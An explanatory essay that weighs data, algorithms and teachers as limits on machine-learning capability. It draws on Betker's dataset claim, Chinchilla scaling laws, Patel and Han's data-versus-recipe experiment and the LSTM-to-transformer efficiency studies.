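# Data, Algorithm or Teacher: What Limits the Capability of a Learned Model

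## The claim, and what data, algorithm, teacher and ceiling mean

In machine learning, a program, called the learner, acquires its behaviour from examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. The examples are the *training data*, which people or machines may have produced. The *algorithm* is the learner's design and training procedure. Most learners also have a *teacher*, which is a person, another model or an automatic checker that supplies examples, labels or grades. Researchers have long disagreed about which of these limits how capable a learner can become, much as people disagree about how much experience, innate talent and schooling each contribute to a person's abilities.

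James Betker's essay *The "it" in AI models is the dataset* (2023) states the strongest form of the view that nearly all the credit for a model's capability belongs to its data. Betker had spent almost a year at OpenAI training large numbers of generative models (programs that produce text or images) and had noticed how alike the results were. He concludes that almost any two models trained on the same dataset will behave alike if both have "enough weights and training time". Weights are the adjustable numbers inside a model. On this view, the architecture (the layout of the network), the hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each training step) and the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the weights) are only ways to apply compute (the arithmetic done in training) to approximating the dataset. A name like ChatGPT therefore refers to a dataset rather than a set of weights.

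The essay is a few paragraphs long and gives impressions, not measurements. *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) provides measurements for the part about images. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step until a picture remains. The researchers trained diffusion models of several designs on one collection of small photographs, started them from the same noise, and got nearly identical pictures. Large models with few training images agreed because they all reproduced those images, while models with many training images agreed on pictures that were new. These results support Betker, but "pretty much every model" is too broad, because two other families of image generator, generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders, showed no such agreement. Whether the models agreed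 therefore depended on the model family, which is part of the algorithm.

For text, *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) offers partial support. It compared over 6,000 checkpoints, which are models saved at various points in training, to see how prediction error on general text relates to error on tests of common sense and knowledge. Changing the training text altered that relation a great deal. Switching between Llama and Mamba, two quite different architectures, barely altered it, nor did changing the model size or the optimizer's settings. The finding concerns how well a model with a given prediction error will do on the tests. It doesn't cover how much compute the model needs to reach that prediction error, which may depend heavily on architecture.

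### Older versions of the claim

In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. In her view, the machine was limited by the knowledge of whoever gave it orders. Turing (1950) quoted her remark and replied that people who believe a machine cannot surprise us falsely assume that a mind that knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. Turing therefore saw value in working out consequences from data and general principles.

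Turing then proposed to build a program that simulates a child's mind and to educate it. Turing held that an adult mind comes from its initial state at birth, its education and its other experience, which is close to a division into algorithm, teacher and data. Turing hoped that the child's brain contained "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", which would make education and other experience matter more than the initial state. But Turing also expected experimenters to try one child machine after another and keep the designs that learned best. The teacher of such a machine would often be largely ignorant of its inner workings, so what the machine does would no longer depend, as Lovelace had held, on what a person knows how to order.

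Half a century later, Banko and Brill (2001) compared the effects of data and algorithms in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*. They worked at Microsoft and wanted a better grammar checker. Their task was to choose between commonly confused words, such as *then* and *than*, from the surrounding words. Well-edited text needs no hand labeling for this task, because the word the writer used is the right answer. Banko and Brill gathered a billion words, a thousand times more than anyone had used for the task, trained four learning methods on larger and larger portions, and tested them on a million words of the Wall Street Journal. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training words, up to the full billion. They suggested that the field rethink how it split time and money between developing algorithms and collecting text. In a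 companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, they reported that the worst of five methods, given about 20 million words, beat the best of them given one million.

The companion paper also contains evidence against the strong claim. More text changed the ranking of the methods but did not make them equal. A very simple learner that memorized neighbouring words was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion. Banko and Brill examined a sample of the errors that one method still made after a billion words. In 57% of them, the sentence contained an informative word that was not in the learner's training text, so more text could help. In 42%, the clues available to the learner, mostly nearby words and their parts of speech, were not enough to determine the right answer, so fixing those errors required a different algorithm rather than more text. Betker could fairly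 reply that such a learner does not meet the condition of "enough weights", but much of the claim then depends on that condition.

Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009) argued in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* that simple models with a lot of data invariably beat more elaborate models with less. One of their examples was a program that fills a hole in a photograph with pixels from other photographs. The same algorithm did poorly with thousands of photographs to draw on and quite well with millions. They also argued that speech recognition and translation had come further than easier tasks, such as sorting documents, because people already produce transcripts and translations in bulk for their own purposes, and these can be used as training data. They thought a trillion words of web text could be a complete model of certain tasks, "if only we knew how to extract the model from the data".

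One can accept the argument of *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) entirely and still think Betker wrong, although the two views are easily confused. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and reward, argued that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit ever cheaper computation have beaten methods into which researchers built their own understanding of a problem. That is a claim about compute and kinds of algorithm, and it need not involve a dataset. Sutton's first example is the chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by massive search, with learning in a minor role, and his Go example stresses search and games that a program plays against itself. The algorithm matters a great deal here, since search and learning keep improving with more computation while hand-built knowledge reaches a plateau. Sutton ends by asking for agents that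 can discover as people do, instead of agents that contain what people have discovered, as a perfect copy of a human dataset would.

### What a language model does when it trains

To see the mathematical core of Betker's claim, one needs to know how a language model is trained on text. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *pretraining*, the first stage, the model is given a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave probability q to the token that did come next, the error for that step is −log q. With natural logarithms, the error is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The average of these errors is the *cross-entropy loss*. After each batch of text, the optimizer moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and it repeats this over billions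 or trillions of tokens.

Suppose that "7 × 8 =" occurs many times in the text, and that 70% of the writers continued with 56 and 30%, wrongly, with 54. A model that gives 56 probability q and 54 probability 1 − q has an average loss of −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q). The loss is 0.693 at q = 0.5, falls to its minimum of 0.611 at q = 0.7, and rises to 0.765 at q = 0.9. To minimize the loss, the model therefore has to match the writers' frequencies, including their mistakes, and giving the correct answer a probability above 70% increases the loss.

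The same holds in general. Write p for the true probabilities of the next token after a given text, and q for the model's probabilities. Then

average loss = H(p) + D(p‖q)

where H(p) = −Σ p log p is the *entropy* of the text, the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows all the frequencies, and D(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q) is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of the mismatch between model and text. To get the equation, write −log q as −log p + log(p/q) and take the average. The divergence cannot be negative. Since log x is never greater than x − 1, the sum Σ p log(q/p) is at most Σ p(q/p − 1), which is at most zero, and it equals zero only where q = p. The entropy does not involve the model at all. A learner can therefore lower its loss only by reducing the mismatch, and it reaches the bottom when its probabilities equal those of the data. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling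 in Language Models* (2026) identifies this floor with the Bayes-optimal loss, the lowest that any predictor could achieve on the text.

Betker is right about learners that reach the minimum. The derivation doesn't involve an architecture or an optimizer, so any two such learners assign the same probabilities and therefore write the same kinds of text with the same frequencies.

The argument assumes a learner that can represent any distribution, a training procedure that finds the minimum, and unlimited data. Real data is finite, and a learner with unlimited capacity that minimizes its loss on a finite sample ends up copying the sample, as Zhang and colleagues saw in large models trained on few images. What a model does between and beyond its examples depends on its *prior*, the assumptions it has before it sees any data, and much of the prior comes from the algorithm. *Steerable by Design*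 (2026) proves that a model reaches the minimum loss when its probabilities match the data for every context that can occur in the distribution. The loss does not constrain the model's answers to questions that could never occur there, so two perfect learners may answer them differently. People want a capable model to answer many questions of this kind.

### The Chinchilla formula

No real model reaches the floor, and a *scaling law* is a fitted formula for how far above it a model will end up. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion weights, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They described the final losses with

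L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of weights, or parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the entropy of the text, which is the loss of an ideal predictor. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's finite size, even if its training is perfect. B/D^β is the extra loss from training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample. The researchers fitted the constants A, B, α and β to their runs. The formula is usually called Chinchilla, after the model they built with its help.

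The published Chinchilla constants were substantially off, most clearly E and β. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a graph in the original paper and could not reproduce its fit. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding added to the error.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
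| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.4 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.37 |

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The corrected formula gives it a loss of 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or about 1.97. An infinitely large model trained on the same tokens would have a loss of 1.89. The floor of 1.82 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about six equally likely tokens.

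In these symbols, Betker's claim is that E is a property of the data, while the algorithm affects only A, B, α and β, which sit in terms that shrink towards zero as the model and the dataset grow. The derivation by Hoffmann and colleagues gives some support to this view, since they trace the size term to the functions that a network of a given size can represent and the data term to the convergence rate of the training procedure. They call for future training approaches that raise both exponents, which would bring the loss close to E sooner without changing E.

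The value of the floor is less certain, because E is extrapolated from models that never reached it. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions for large runs get worse as the gap in compute between those runs and the fitted ones widens. The floor also depends on what the learner sees. A model that receives an informative signal with each passage can go below the floor for the text alone, and *Steerable by Design* shows that the difference equals the information the signal carries about the passage.

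### Why a floor on error is not a ceiling on skill

A *ceiling* here is the highest capability that a learner reaches under given conditions, however long it trains. The loss cannot go below E, but this does not establish a matching limit on skill. In practice the loss is a good guide to skill, at least over the range in which people have trained models. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared models of different sizes, trained with different ways of stretching a limited dataset, and found that results on reading and common-sense tests all fell on one curve when plotted against the loss. But averages over many tasks can hide changes in individual skills. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) followed a small model, Pythia 160M, whose loss fell steadily from 3.73 to 2.80 between training steps 1,000 and 5,000. Over the same steps, its accuracy at working out which of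 two people a sentence refers to dropped below chance and then recovered.

This is because the loss weights every token equally. Some of the entropy in E comes from choices that have no right answer, such as the name a novelist gives a minor character. A model at the floor still cannot predict the name, and being able to would not make it more capable. Other tokens are harder to predict than they were to write. Anyone can multiply two large primes and print the product followed by its factors, but predicting the factors from the product requires factoring it. Text of this kind has a low floor, and a model that reached that floor would have done something harder than the writers did.

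A model's skill also depends on how one uses it. The ideal learner in the multiplication example gives 56 a probability of 70% and has a loss of 0.611. If it draws answers at random according to its probabilities, it is right seven times in ten, like the writers. If it always gives the most likely answer, it is right every time, with the same weights and the same loss. This effect helped one chess model play better than the players whose games it learned from. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) explains that errors in the predicted probabilities generally add up as an answer gets longer, so the loss on whole answers can be large. In the paper's experiment, a model with a large loss of this kind still succeeded when it made several attempts and a selection step kept the best.

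### Speed, ceiling and the level of the teacher

Betker's essay combines three questions that are better kept separate. The first is what sets the speed of learning, meaning how much data and compute a learner needs to reach a given level. The second is what sets the ceiling, and the third is whether that ceiling lies at the level of the teacher.

The essay accepts that factors other than the dataset affect learning speed, since it describes them all as means of delivering compute efficiently. In Banko and Brill's curves, a better method was worth at most about a twentyfold difference in text for their task, at the low end of the scale. Speed and ceiling are hard to tell apart in practice, though, because training time is finite. In any feasible experiment, a learner that is a thousand times slower than another looks like one with a lower ceiling.

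*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes a position close to Betker's. It holds that pretraining sets the true ceiling, because later training cannot draw out a capability that the model never acquired during pretraining. Its evidence is that a small amount of further training is enough to make a pretrained model reason in explicit steps, which suggests that the model already had the ability. That inference is reasonable for these cases, but it does not establish that much more training of a different kind would add nothing.

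The teacher's level is separate from the ceiling set by the data, which can lie above or below the level of the people who produced the data. Banko and Brill also ran a small test of this, using the learner as its own teacher. They trained ten classifiers on a million correctly labelled words, had them label more text, and kept the labels on which all ten agreed. For *then* and *than*, accuracy rose from 96.2% with the correct labels alone to 97.2% when the pool of text was 100 million words, then fell to 95.9% at 500 million. With correct labels on the full billion words, it was 98.8%. The pupil therefore passed its teacher at first, but with more text the teacher's mistakes brought its accuracy below where it started, whereas more correct labels kept improving it.

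A *teacher* can demonstrate or grade. A teacher who demonstrates produces examples for the learner to imitate. The writers of a text collection are teachers in this sense, mostly without knowing it. A teacher who grades marks the learner's own attempts. Turing pointed out that if a pupil has no other channel, the information that reaches it cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. His example was a child who has to discover the text of a poem by guessing and is hit for every wrong guess, which would mean many blows before the child learned the poem. A single demonstrated token from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry up to about 15.6 bits of information, while a mark of right or wrong can carry at most one.

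Demonstrating and grading are mathematically close. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) treats cross-entropy training, in which a model imitates a demonstrator, as a special case of policy-gradient learning, in which a model tries something and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earns a reward. In imitation, only the demonstrator's token earns a reward. But a demonstrator has to produce a good answer, while a grader only has to recognize one, which is far easier for many problems. A grader can therefore train a pupil to give better answers than the grader could produce alone, provided that the pupil sometimes finds a good answer to begin with.

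A teacher may also design the course, choosing what the learner meets, how much of it and in what order, without demonstrating or grading anything. To measure the value of such choices, Banko and Brill had ten classifiers vote on unlabelled text, then picked passages for labelling, half of them at random and half from those on which the votes were most divided. The learner reached a higher accuracy than it did with the same number of passages taken without selection, and the gain grew with the size of the pool to choose from. When they picked only the most disputed passages, the sample contained too many hard cases. The algorithm and the source of the labels were the same throughout. Anyone who says that the dataset determines everything is counting this selection as part of the dataset, although a builder can do it well or badly.

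## Seven years of model designs trained on seven years of text collections

Forecasters usually divide AI progress into two parts. Developers train with more compute each year, and they get more capability from each unit of compute. The second part is called "algorithmic progress", although in practice the term covers everything that extra compute does not explain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated its pace from over 200 test results of language models between 2012 and 2023. The compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 90% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 22 months.

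In August 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge objected that most of this algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Millidge compared Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, with Qwen3, which Alibaba released in 2025, and argued that Qwen3 is far more capable even though the two have practically the same architecture and training setup. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, whereas Qwen3 was also trained on large amounts of machine-written mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, much of it similar to the material in standard tests. Millidge also pointed out that Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell human-made training data to AI developers, each had revenue of around a billion dollars a year.

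Millidge was arguing from experience, without measurements, and proposed an experiment to settle the matter. It would take one *recipe* (a complete published set of choices about architecture, optimizer and training settings) from 2022 and one from 2025. Models would be trained with each recipe on text collections from both years, using the same compute, to see whether the newer recipe or the newer text brought the improvement. Millidge expected the text to matter more. The experiment comes close to testing Betker's claim directly, because it varies the dataset and the algorithm separately.

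### The experiment

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports such an experiment with seven years instead of two. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Jerry Han and Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, chose one open recipe that included that year's publicly known improvements. The series begins with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and ends with OLMo-2, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The recipes differ in the optimizer, the starting weights, how the network encodes each token's position, and several parts of its internal arithmetic.

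They also chose one public text collection for each year. The oldest, OpenWebText, contains web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and has about 9 billion tokens after filtering. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on scrapes of the whole web. Its makers trained a classifier to predict which pages would improve a model and used it to decide which to keep. Patel and Han then trained combinations of recipes and collections with between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP (one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation).

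Patel and Han scored the resulting models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. They could not rank the models by loss, since every text collection has its own floor E and a model may have a low loss merely because its text is easy to predict.

The main result is a pair of *compute efficiency gains*. A compute efficiency gain is how many times less compute a new method or dataset needs to match the performance of an old one. Researchers measure it by training both versions at several levels of compute and plotting their scores against the logarithm of compute. The horizontal distance between the two curves gives the gain. Suppose the old version scores 40 with 10^18 FLOP and 45 with 10^19, while the new version scores 45 with 10^18. The new version needs a tenth of the compute to score 45, so the gain is tenfold. If the score rises by b points for every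 tenfold increase in compute, a change that adds d points gives a gain of 10^(d/b).

At 10^19 FLOP, the change in data from 2019 to 2025 was worth a factor of 12.0 and the change in recipes a factor of 3.7. Patel and Han describe this as 3.24 times more gain from data. Because such factors are supposed to multiply, it is fairer to compare their logarithms, and on that scale data accounts for about two thirds of the progress and recipes for one third. The factors are sensitive to small errors in the scores. With the slope in the example above, 5 points per tenfold increase in compute, a 12-fold gain corresponds to 5.4 points and a 3.7-fold gain to 2.8. A one-point error would multiply or divide either factor by about 1.6.

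The 12-fold data gain at this scale probably came from the kind of text in the newer collections rather than the quantity. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and the usual recommendation since Chinchilla is about 20 tokens per parameter. A run of 10^19 FLOP that follows it has about 290 million parameters and reads 5.8 billion tokens. OpenWebText is large enough to supply that without repeating a page, so its size would not have limited runs that stayed near this ratio.

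### Whether the two gains multiply

Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, meaning that a better recipe helps about as much on one text collection as on another. Their linear model, in which each recipe and each collection adds a fixed number of points to the score, accounted for 88% of the variance. If the points add and the curves are straight and parallel, the factors should multiply, because 10^((d + m)/b) equals 10^(d/b) times 10^(m/b), where d is the number of points from the data and m the number from the recipe. The joint gain should then be 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44.

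The yearly rates in the same study are inconsistent with this. They are 1.51-fold for data, 1.24-fold for recipes and 1.57-fold for both together. Over six years, the first two compound to about 12 and 3.6, as expected, but the third compounds to only about 15.

An additive fit that accounts for 88% of the variance is compatible with such a large shortfall. The four corners of the grid show how: old recipe with old data, new data alone, new recipe alone, and both. If the joint gain is 15, the base-10 logarithms of their gains are 0, 1.08, 0.57 and 1.18. The best additive fit to those four numbers accounts for 94% of their variance, even though the joint gain, which matters most for measuring progress, is only a third of the product of the separate gains.

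The improvements may overlap. For instance, a recipe that copes better with messy text helps less when the text has already been cleaned. If both single gains start from the 2019 baseline, the new recipe adds only a further factor of 1.25 to a model that already has the new data, while the new data adds a factor of four to a model that already has the new recipe.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found such an overlap among changes to the algorithm alone. Multiplying the gains they measured from individual changes predicted a combined gain of 21.7-fold, but the actual gain was 7.9-fold. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T. Testing one change at a time therefore overestimates what each contributed. On a logarithmic scale, their combined gain was 67% of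 the prediction, and Patel and Han's was 71%.

The shape of the curves could also produce the discrepancy. Models with very little compute do hardly better than guessing on multiple-choice questions, which flattens the curves at the lower end, and the distance between two curves that are not parallel depends on where one measures it. Noise could contribute too, because each cell of the grid comes from one seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. Patel and Han ran several seeds elsewhere to get cleaner bounds. None of these explanations obviously reverses the ranking of data over recipes, and an overlap would widen data's lead. But forecasts should not treat the figure of 44 as a measurement.

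### Larger models and looser filters

A run of 10^19 FLOP is tiny. Training Chinchilla took almost 60,000 times as much compute, by the same rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Patel and Han expect the comparison to change with scale, for two reasons.

First, the 3.7-fold gain leaves out a large part of what recipes contributed. Much research on model design aimed to make very large runs possible, rather than to reach a given score with less compute. It kept the weight updates from exploding or vanishing and reduced the demands on memory and on communication between chips. FlashAttention, for example, computes one of the main steps in a language model while moving far less data in and out of memory. An experiment with small models captures almost none of this benefit, because small models never needed such improvements.

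The other reason concerns data. Small models have little capacity, so their builders have to choose training data carefully. Large models have room for almost everything, and Patel and Han suggest that it may be best to train them on any text that is even remotely useful. Heavy filtering also leaves less text, so a large training run has to repeat it many times.

*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) had already shown part of this effect in image-and-text models. It compared filters that kept different shares of the best-rated examples. With training on 32 million examples, keeping only the top 10–20% worked best and keeping 40% worked worst. At 640 million, the order reversed because the small selection had lost its usefulness through repetition.

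Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested the idea at its extreme with language models. They drew a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and made five filtered versions of it. The loosest filter kept about half of the sample and the strictest, a standard pipeline called DCLM-Baseline, kept 2.1%. They trained models of many sizes on the raw sample and on each filtered version for as long as training helped, then measured the loss on three separate collections of cleaner text. For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, most of the filtered versions gave a lower loss than the raw sample throughout training. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the raw sample gave a lower loss than all five filtered versions after enough training.

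They then deliberately added two kinds of junk, strings of invented words and extra web pages with the words of each page in random order. Both made small models worse. But with the shuffled pages, the model with 330 million parameters eventually did better than on the original sample alone, except when the shuffled text was eight times the size of the sample. In that case, its loss was still falling when training stopped. The researchers' explanation is that a shuffled page about France still has "Paris" somewhere near "France", and a large enough model can use that.

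Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with samples of up to 10 billion tokens and fitted a formula for the compute at which raw text outperforms filtered text. For a pool of 240 trillion tokens, the formula gives about 10^30 FLOP, roughly ten thousand times the 10^26 FLOP that Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* mentions as the present size of training runs. This is a long extrapolation, since the pool is 24,000 times larger than the largest sample. On this evidence, filters still help at current scales, though perhaps looser ones than small experiments favour, and Patel and Han's picture of builders who train on everything describes a later stage.

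Larger runs also suggest that the choice of text still matters well beyond 10^19 FLOP. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports runs by Nvidia in which models with 8 billion parameters were each trained on a trillion tokens, using about 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP. The average score on ten tests was 60.1 with one collection, 57.0 with a second and 53.2 with a third. All three were recent, carefully filtered collections, so the comparison includes nothing as old as OpenWebText. The spread of about seven points was larger than the gain from the paper's proposed architecture, so the paper holds the data fixed when it compares architectures.

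The quantity of text also matters at larger scales, which favors the newer collections. Earlier research found that repeating text brings diminishing returns after about four passes. At 20 tokens per parameter, four passes through OpenWebText are enough for a run of only about 4 × 10^20 FLOP. Beyond that, a model would run short of text on this 2019 collection but not on a collection hundreds of times larger. As scale increases, strict selection may matter less and having more pages may matter more, but a grid that stops at 10^19 FLOP cannot show the balance between them.

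Two more limits apply at every model size. OLMES measures easy question answering, so a classifier that selects pages useful for such questions will raise the score. Mohri and colleagues note that earlier work found filtering with a quality classifier can improve test results without improving the loss on high-quality text. Some of the 12-fold gain may therefore reflect a better match between the training text and the test, which is what Millidge meant in saying that Llama 2 would probably beat Qwen3 on obscure forum posts from 2008. Patel and Han also did not test whether synthetic data, or model-generated training text, can enlarge a collection without harming the model, although the laboratories use it widely.

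The series ends in 2025, and progress has sped up since. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models on a fixed set of its own code. The average loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. The fixed test text makes the losses comparable across models, but the trend combines the effects of compute, recipes and data, so it cannot show which of them caused the acceleration.

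### An algorithm that changes the slope

Patel and Han's comparison begins in 2019, when GPT-2 already used the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. A transformer can draw directly on any earlier token in the passage when it predicts the next one. Its main predecessor, the LSTM (long short-term memory), reads one token at a time and has to carry whatever it needs in a running memory. The switch from LSTMs to transformers may be the largest algorithmic change of the period, but the comparison starts too late to measure it.

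Gundlach and colleagues studied a longer period, from 2012 to 2023, over which the usual estimates imply a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older or simpler one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. A newer way to encode token positions reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, a newer activation function (the simple formula each unit applies to its input) by 1.17, and the AdamW optimizer by 1.67 compared with a simpler one. Even combined, gains of this size fall far short of 22,000-fold.

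They then trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes on the same text, a filtered web collection called C4, and fitted a curve to the best loss that each design reached at each level of compute C:

loss − 1.9 = A / C^α

The exponent α, which sets how quickly the loss approaches its floor, was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. On logarithmic axes the two loss curves are straight lines with different slopes, so the distance between them, which is the compute efficiency gain, keeps widening. To match the loss that a transformer reaches with about 10^15 FLOP, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute. At about 3 × 10^16 FLOP, it needed 29 times as much. The first version of the paper had 6.3 and 26 instead. To match a transformer with compute C, an LSTM needs compute that grows as C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The transformer's advantage therefore grows as C^0.39, a factor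 of about 2.4 for every tenfold increase in C.

Later improvements to the transformer, by contrast, moved the line sideways but barely changed its slope. With four of its components replaced by older ones, the transformer had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern version's, and needed only about 1.33 times as much compute.

When the researchers fitted the floor separately for the modern transformer, the older transformer and the LSTM, they got a value close to 1.9 for all three, which supports Betker's view that the floor is a property of the data. The evidence is weak, because none of these models came near the floor and the fit allowed only values between 1.3 and 2.2. Even if the floor is shared, that matters little in practice, because an LSTM would need hundreds or thousands of times as much compute to keep up.

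The size of the gain depends on a very long extrapolation. The largest LSTM runs in the first version used less than 10^17 FLOP, and the researchers extended the lines to about 10^23 FLOP, which gave a total gain over the LSTM of more than 20,000-fold. A trend line through notable AI models reached that amount of compute in 2024 and 2025, though the largest training runs used far more. The revised version gives a gain of 3,360-fold for 2023, at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The switch from the LSTM to the transformer accounts for a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and amount of text (the Chinchilla result) for 3.7, and all the other changes together for 2.6. If the difference between the exponents were 25% smaller or larger than measured, with the line still passing through the results at 10^16 FLOP, the total would be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

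The researchers acknowledge that better settings for the LSTM could also narrow the gap, because few people have tried to scale one up. The calculation of the 3.7-fold factor uses the original Chinchilla constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues found to be substantially inaccurate. However, Gundlach and colleagues may underestimate the gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. They count a constant twofold gain, but Forethought points to two studies in which the gain grew with compute, one of which put it at sevenfold at 10^22 FLOP and the other at twentyfold at 10^20. The slope result seems more secure than any total because it appears within the range of the experiments.

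If algorithms change slopes, the usual way of measuring algorithmic progress is misleading. Suppose developers adopted the transformer and mixture of experts once, then only trained larger models. Their efficiency would appear to rise by about 63% a year relative to the LSTM, because each larger run benefits more from the same invention. It would not rise at all relative to an ordinary transformer if mixture of experts gives a constant twofold gain. Ho and colleagues' halving every eight months may include much of this effect. The effect also matters for forecasts in which AI research accelerates itself without more compute, although Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects it to be small there.

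The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Both find modest gains from changes to the transformer after its invention. Patel and Han find larger gains from data over the same years, while Gundlach and colleagues find the large gain from algorithms in the years before. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments with data. They estimate from the literature that it gave at most a threefold gain, but note that the makers of the DCLM collection claimed tenfold and that newer collections such as UltraFineWeb might matter more. They also measured loss on one text collection, which is a natural way to compare algorithms but is poorly suited to detecting gains from better data.

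### Who gets the credit for a filter

The division between data and algorithm also depends on whether selecting and writing text counts as work on the data or on the algorithm. Anson Ho, first author on the 2024 estimate, reconsidered it in a later review for Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI. Ho groups better algorithms and better data together as "software" and calls the older name, algorithmic progress, a bit of a misnomer. Ho's rough guess is that software becomes about ten times more efficient each year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times.

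Ho then asks whether algorithms alone could be responsible. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so progress of tenfold a year implies a gain of about a millionfold. Ho doubts that the differences between their architectures explain so much. The review names better data and slope-changing algorithms as the likely explanations and credits Millidge with the best argument for data. Ho is still not convinced that these account for the whole gain, partly because some studies tried to exclude models trained on synthetic data and still found very fast progress.

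Synthetic data complicates the count further. *Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho cites, kept 97% of the capability of the larger model it learned from and used only 3% of that model's training compute. By the usual accounting, which leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, this is an efficiency gain of more than thirtyfold. Distillation does save compute for someone who wants a copy of an existing model, but it does not help the builder of the most capable model get more capability from the same compute, since that builder has no better model to copy.

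In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) separates data from algorithms and sorts the improvements into five groups. The first is changes to the core learning algorithm, including architecture and optimizer. Byrnes estimates that, apart from the transformer and its proper settings, these have brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018. The second group lets models handle longer passages. The third fits the training program to particular hardware. This work never ends because hardware keeps changing, but its gains are limited because a chip cannot be more than fully used. The fourth is better data, in which Byrnes includes human experts' work, filtering and distillation. The fifth contains changes that cannot sensibly be expressed as efficiency, such as training models to reason at length before they answer.

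As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It costs about $73 to train, roughly 600 times less than the $43,000 or so that GPT-2 cost in 2019. Byrnes suggests that the reduction could come from 6-fold cheaper hardware, 5-fold better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold better use of the hardware and 8-fold better data. These factors are guesses, chosen to multiply to 600, and Byrnes offers them only to show that the overall picture is plausible. They are not far from Patel and Han's measurements.

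| Source | Period and scale | Data | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025, measured at 10^19 FLOP | 12.0× | 3.7× |
| Byrnes, on nanochat | 2019–2026, at the level of GPT-2 | 8× (guess) | 5× (guess) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023, extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | up to 3× (from the literature) | 3,360×, mostly from the transformer |

Even the largest factor after the transformer in Gundlach and colleagues' account is hard to classify. Before Chinchilla, developers followed advice to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that they should increase the amount of text as fast as the size of the model. Gundlach and colleagues count the resulting gain as algorithmic because it comes from dividing the compute differently, but the builder does this by giving the model more training data.

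Filtering raises the same difficulty. UltraFineWeb is a dataset, but it is also the output of a program containing a trained classifier, whose design its makers had to test and tune. Someone could run the same classifier during training, skip every page it rejects, and call this a better algorithm, although the learner would train on the same pages. Nemotron-CC, the best of the three collections in the Nvidia runs, goes further, because its makers had a model rewrite web pages, which can improve a dataset without adding any knowledge about the world. *Physics of Language Models* suggests this rewriting as one likely reason for the collection's quality, since earlier work by the same researchers had found that models learn a fact properly when they see it in varied wording.

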